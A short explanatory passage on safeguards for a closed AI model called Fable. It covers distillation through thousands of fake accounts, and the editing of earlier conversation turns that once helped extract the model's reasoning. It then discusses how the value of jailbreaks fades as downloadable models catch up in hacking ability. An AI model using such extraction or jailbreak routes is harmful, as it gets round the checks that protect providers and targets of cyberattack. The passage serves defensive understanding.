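Someone can also copy a closed model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Anthropic says that distillers often use thousands of fake accounts and can release the copied abilities without adequate safeguards. Fable's classifiers screen for such attempts, and new customers can no longer edit earlier parts of a conversation in a way that helped distillers extract the model's reasoning.

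Safeguards on a closed model matter most while no downloadable model can do the same things. AISI found that downloadable models were only months behind closed ones at hacking, so a jailbreak of Fable 5 that would have scored high on capability gain in June might score low by December. Those months are still useful if software makers use them to find and patch flaws. Once downloadable models catch up, an attacker no longer needs a provider's model, and the pump firm has to rely on its own patches, segmentation and backups.
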